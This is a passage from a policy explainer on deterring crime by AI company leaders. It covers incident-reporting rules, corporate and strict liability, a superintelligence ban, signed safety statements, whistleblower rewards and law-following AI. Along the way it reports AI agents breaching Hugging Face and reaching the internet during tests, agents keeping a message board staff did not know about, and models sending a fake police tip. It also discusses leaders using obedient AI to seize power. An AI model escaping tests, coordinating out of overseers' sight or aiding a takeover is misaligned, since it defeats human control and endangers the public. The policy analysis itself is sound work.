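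One answer is to punish hiding an accident much more heavily than the accident itself. A law could make a prompt and full report a defence, or at least a reason for a far lighter penalty, and make it a felony to knowingly hide an accident that the company had to report. Similarly, American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental rule violation by reporting it within ten days. The law's protection would have to exclude deliberate crimes, or a leader could commit one and then confess just before being caught.

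The US government has so far only made threats. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm. It said it would not tolerate "delayed notification", Stanciuc reports.

#### Who would bring the cases?

Baker doesn't trust the federal Justice Department to use these powers well. He says nobody would expect Attorney General Todd Blanche to act against AI companies in the public interest, and predicts that Blanche would be more likely to prosecute to get a payoff for dropping the case. This prediction is not a finding about any case. The department says it pursues individual wrongdoers.

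If executives think prosecutions depend on politics, they have a reason to spend money on political allies instead of safeguards. To avoid this, Baker suggests private lawsuits and state prosecutions, which a presidential pardon can't undo. The Hawley–Murphy bill would also let state attorneys general bring criminal cases.

But most state attorneys general are elected politicians too. Florida's James Uthmeier compared ChatGPT's answers to murder without any public evidence that someone at OpenAI intended a killing. With fifty possible prosecutors, it is more likely that somebody will bring a good case when Washington won't, but also that somebody will bring a bad one for publicity. Judges and juries can stop bad cases, and prosecutors have much less room to bring them under a narrowly written offence than under one that depends on the word "reasonable".

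### Making the company answer for what its AI does

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a crime that doesn't require proof of a guilty mind. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed the system and deployed it, even if only internally. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

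Slabe's proposal is based on a British law under which a large organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud by people acting for it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures. The proposal would suit a case like the Hugging Face breach. If the harm passed the threshold, OpenAI would have to show in public that restarting its tests on 7 July was reasonable, and it holds most of the evidence about that.

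This would make the company more likely to be convicted, but the person who took the risk might lose very little. Shareholders would pay most of any fine, as they do with other corporate penalties. Slabe answers that a conviction also threatens the careers of the company's officers, and that a court could withdraw a model or put the company on probation. Losing a flagship model would probably frighten a founder more than a fine would.

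Legislators could also add penalties for individuals. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences, under which officers faced up to 25 years in prison if negligence caused a death at work. Slabe expects offences like the proposed one to produce few convictions and sees their purpose as changing how companies behave.

#### Paying for harm regardless of fault

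The White House prefers lawsuits as the way to keep AI companies careful. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Whether to adopt strict liability or hold only careless companies liable is a core dispute, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Paul Ohm, the law professor who compared OpenAI's agents to employees, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

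No-fault liability makes the consequences of harm more severe for the company. Supporters also argue that it removes a reason to avoid testing. In the online discussion of *We should push for no fault liability*, one commenter pointed out that if companies pay only when they are negligent, a test that reveals a danger can later be used to prove negligence, so a company might prefer not to test. If it has to pay anyway, the test can only help it avoid harm.

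That seems right for tests before an accident. After an accident, though, a company that will have to pay for any harm somebody discovers still has a reason not to search its records for harm nobody has noticed. To counter that, the law would need to separately require companies to report harm, or reduce what they pay when they do.

The original proposal in that discussion went further and would have held a company criminally liable as if it had itself done whatever its AI did. Another commenter replied that when a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the medical bills and may have been negligent, but it would be absurd to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Slabe also rejects strict criminal liability, arguing that convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express.

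### Banning the most dangerous systems

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to the Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI.

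A ban would change what prosecutors have to prove. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen to breach Hugging Face, but large training runs are always started deliberately. If the run itself were illegal, a leader who approved it knowing what it was meant to produce would knowingly commit the offence. The leader would be personally at risk only if the law allowed individuals to be imprisoned.

A ban would help most against a leader who might use AI to seize power. In the earlier example, an attempt made sense if its chance of success was above 9%, and heavier punishment raised that threshold only a little. A ban that kept AI too weak for a takeover could hold the chance of success below 1%, and it would work while there was still a government able to enforce it.

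A law against building AI systems with certain traits would be hard to define well. Developers can't always predict what a system will be able to do, so a leader might start a legal project and find that the system had developed a forbidden trait. If the list of traits is broad enough to cover existing products, as Reason's headline suggests, the law would make ordinary business a crime, and juries might be reluctant to convict. A limit on computing power or certain kinds of experiment would be easier to understand and check, but developers could get round it by finding more efficient methods.

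Leaders of AI companies in other countries might also carry on despite an American ban. The ban could still deter American executives, but foreign competition would give them a tempting excuse to break it, because they could tell themselves that someone worse would win if they didn't.

### Making leaders tell the truth

According to Roll Call, AI executives signed a commitment to certain safety values at the White House on 29 September 2026, and Donald Trump called the commitment "morally binding". By contrast, Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act legally requires the chief executive and finance chief of a public company to certify each periodic financial report. Someone who certifies a report while knowing that it breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

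Congress could require the same for safety. The head of an AI company might have to sign a statement every three months listing the company's serious incidents, the safety tests it had run and any safeguards it had switched off. This would mainly raise the chance of conviction, since one identifiable person would have vouched for the facts. It might also prevent some crimes. Executives often slide into fraud without noticing when it becomes a crime, and that would be harder to miss if they had to sign a statement and could go to prison for lying in it.

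But signing a false statement doesn't prove that the signer knew it was false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the founder of the American hospital company HealthSouth, of charges that included falsely certifying its accounts, although several of his former finance chiefs had testified against him. Standards for AI safety are also less settled than those for accounting, so a leader who certifies that a model is "safe" may sincerely believe it.

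The second problem is easier to fix than the first. The statement should cover facts that somebody can check, such as whether agents got onto the internet during a test, and not general assurances. To fix the first, lawmakers could copy another section of Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302, which also requires executives to certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to them. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the agents' message board, although staff had found one in June. A chief executive who had to certify the company's reporting system might have asked about this sooner.

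#### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes duties of this kind on companies. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

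New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Both laws mainly improve detection, and their penalties are civil and small. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered by the strictest rules. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law allows a chief executive to be imprisoned for a false report.

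The reporting rules also leave out many incidents. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Under SB 53, for instance, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the breach. Reports of escapes that did no serious harm may be the most useful, because a company can still act on those warnings.

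Supporters can reply that even a weak reporting law creates a record, which prosecutors could use to show that a company told the state one thing and investors another. Congress also has stronger proposals to consider. The FRONTIER Act, from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would add incident reports and independent audits, according to Slabe. Another bill by Hawley, with Senator Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

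### Protecting and paying people who report crimes

A chief executive usually needs help to commit a serious crime, so employees are often the first people who could report it. Suppose three people know about a fraud, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If protection and rewards raise each person's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 49%. In the worked example, if these reports are the only means of detection, this increases the expected penalty from about $16 million to $29 million without longer prison sentences.

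SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. An engineer on another team who discovers a secret may have to rely on general employment law, which works best when the conduct is clearly illegal, and much of what people fear from AI is not clearly illegal.

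In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover more of these cases. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security flaws or serious dangers to the public, and let those who lose their jobs for reporting seek reinstatement and double back pay.

California's SB 53 offers no rewards to whistleblowers. Staff at AI companies can get a reward from the SEC for reporting that their company deceived investors. The SEC pays 10 to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, so a $50 million penalty could bring a whistleblower between $5 million and $15 million. A similar reward for exposing false safety reports would need much larger penalties than SB 53's, because even 30% of a $1 million penalty, or $300,000, is little compensation for losing a career at a leading AI company.

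Some evidence suggests that rewards lead more employees to expose fraud. In a 2010 study of exposed corporate frauds, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees had revealed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% elsewhere. Rewards are more often available in health care because companies there often bill the government, and federal law pays people who expose fraud against it. The industries differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

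Critics worry that paid informants will make false accusations, or wait for a small problem to become an expensive one. Paying only when a case succeeds discourages false accusations, and paying more for early reports would discourage waiting. A harder problem is that AI may replace the informants. If a leader needs only one human helper instead of three, and that person has a 20% chance of talking, the chance of detection falls back to 20%.

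### AI that refuses illegal orders

If AI systems are going to replace human accomplices, developers could build them to refuse to help with crimes, as a decent employee would. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It calls agents without such limits "AI henchmen" and argues that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

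This would require changing the law, which currently gives duties to people and organisations. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to design agents that obey them. Older schemes involved translating a few laws into computer code, which worked badly with vague words like "reasonable". Current AI systems can read ordinary legal texts and reason about them, so they don't need this translation.

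This proposal would make it harder for leaders to commit crimes. Suppose a leader with fully obedient AI has a 20% chance of seizing power, well above the 9% that makes an attempt worthwhile in the earlier example. If AI systems refuse to help and the chance falls to 5%, the leader no longer has a reason to try, even though the threat of prison is unchanged. O’Keefe and colleagues see their proposal as a complement to liability where liability is weak, as in government, where officials often have legal immunity.

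Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, objected to an early version of the proposal to build AI that follows the law. He argued that guaranteeing this would be extremely difficult and hardly worth the effort. In his view, if developers can make AI do what its owner wants, courts can hold the owner responsible, and police with their own AI can catch owners who break the law. He also pointed out that an employer who wants to speed can replace a law-abiding chauffeur with one who is willing to speed.

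Cullen O'Keefe replied that a capable AI might hide its crimes better than a human could. Its owner would then do best by supervising it as little as possible and letting it break the law. Human employees have their own reasons to refuse, since they can go to prison too.

Shah's case for enforcement is reasonable for ordinary crimes, but much weaker for a leader who is trying to take control of the police. His chauffeur example has a more serious problem, because the head of an AI company is the person best placed to build an agent that doesn't refuse to break the law, or to stop an existing agent from refusing. Law-following AI therefore protects the public from its developer only if outsiders can check which systems the company runs and whether they have been altered. Until they can, it protects the public better from customers who break the law than from the company itself.

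Some orders would also be hard for an agent to judge. Anthropic and Meta downloaded millions of pirated books years before judges ruled on whether using them was lawful. An agent that accepted every plausible excuse would have downloaded the books, but a business would have no use for an agent that refused every legally doubtful order. It makes sense to start with the core of criminal and constitutional law, because it is much easier to set a rule against helping with a coup or hacking a stranger's computer.

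### Which proposals have evidence behind them?

Nobody has yet measured how any of these proposals affects crime by the leaders of AI companies. The best available evidence comes from other industries, and it is uneven.

| Proposal | Status in the United States | What it mainly changes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting leaders for dangerous carelessness | Possible for some harms | Conviction | Mixed studies of punishment |
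| AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposed | Conviction | Theory, plus the same mixed studies |
| Crime of failing to prevent AI harm | Proposed | Conviction of the company | Theory |
| Strict civil liability | Proposed | Severity for the company | Theory |
| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed | Ability to offend | Theory |
| Signed safety statements | Exists only for accounts | Conviction | Theory; effect on fraud unclear |
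| Incident reports and published safety frameworks | Law in California; New York from January 2027 | Detection | Theory |
| Government testing and outside audits | Proposed | Detection | Measured for inspections, with inconsistent results |
| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Partly in force | Detection | Some measured effects |
| Law-following AI | Proposed | Ability to offend | Theory |

Most of the measured deterrent effects come from detection, which also has the largest effect in the formula. Politicians give more attention to tougher criminal laws, but a new offence adds little deterrence if the only people who know about the crime work for the offender. Inspectors and better protection for employees who report crimes would make the existing fraud laws deter more.

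The two proposals that reduce the ability to offend rest entirely on theory, because no company head has ever had this kind of power to misuse. The lack of evidence is a weak reason to reject them, because although governments can improve an inspection programme by studying the frauds it misses, they may not get another chance after a successful takeover.
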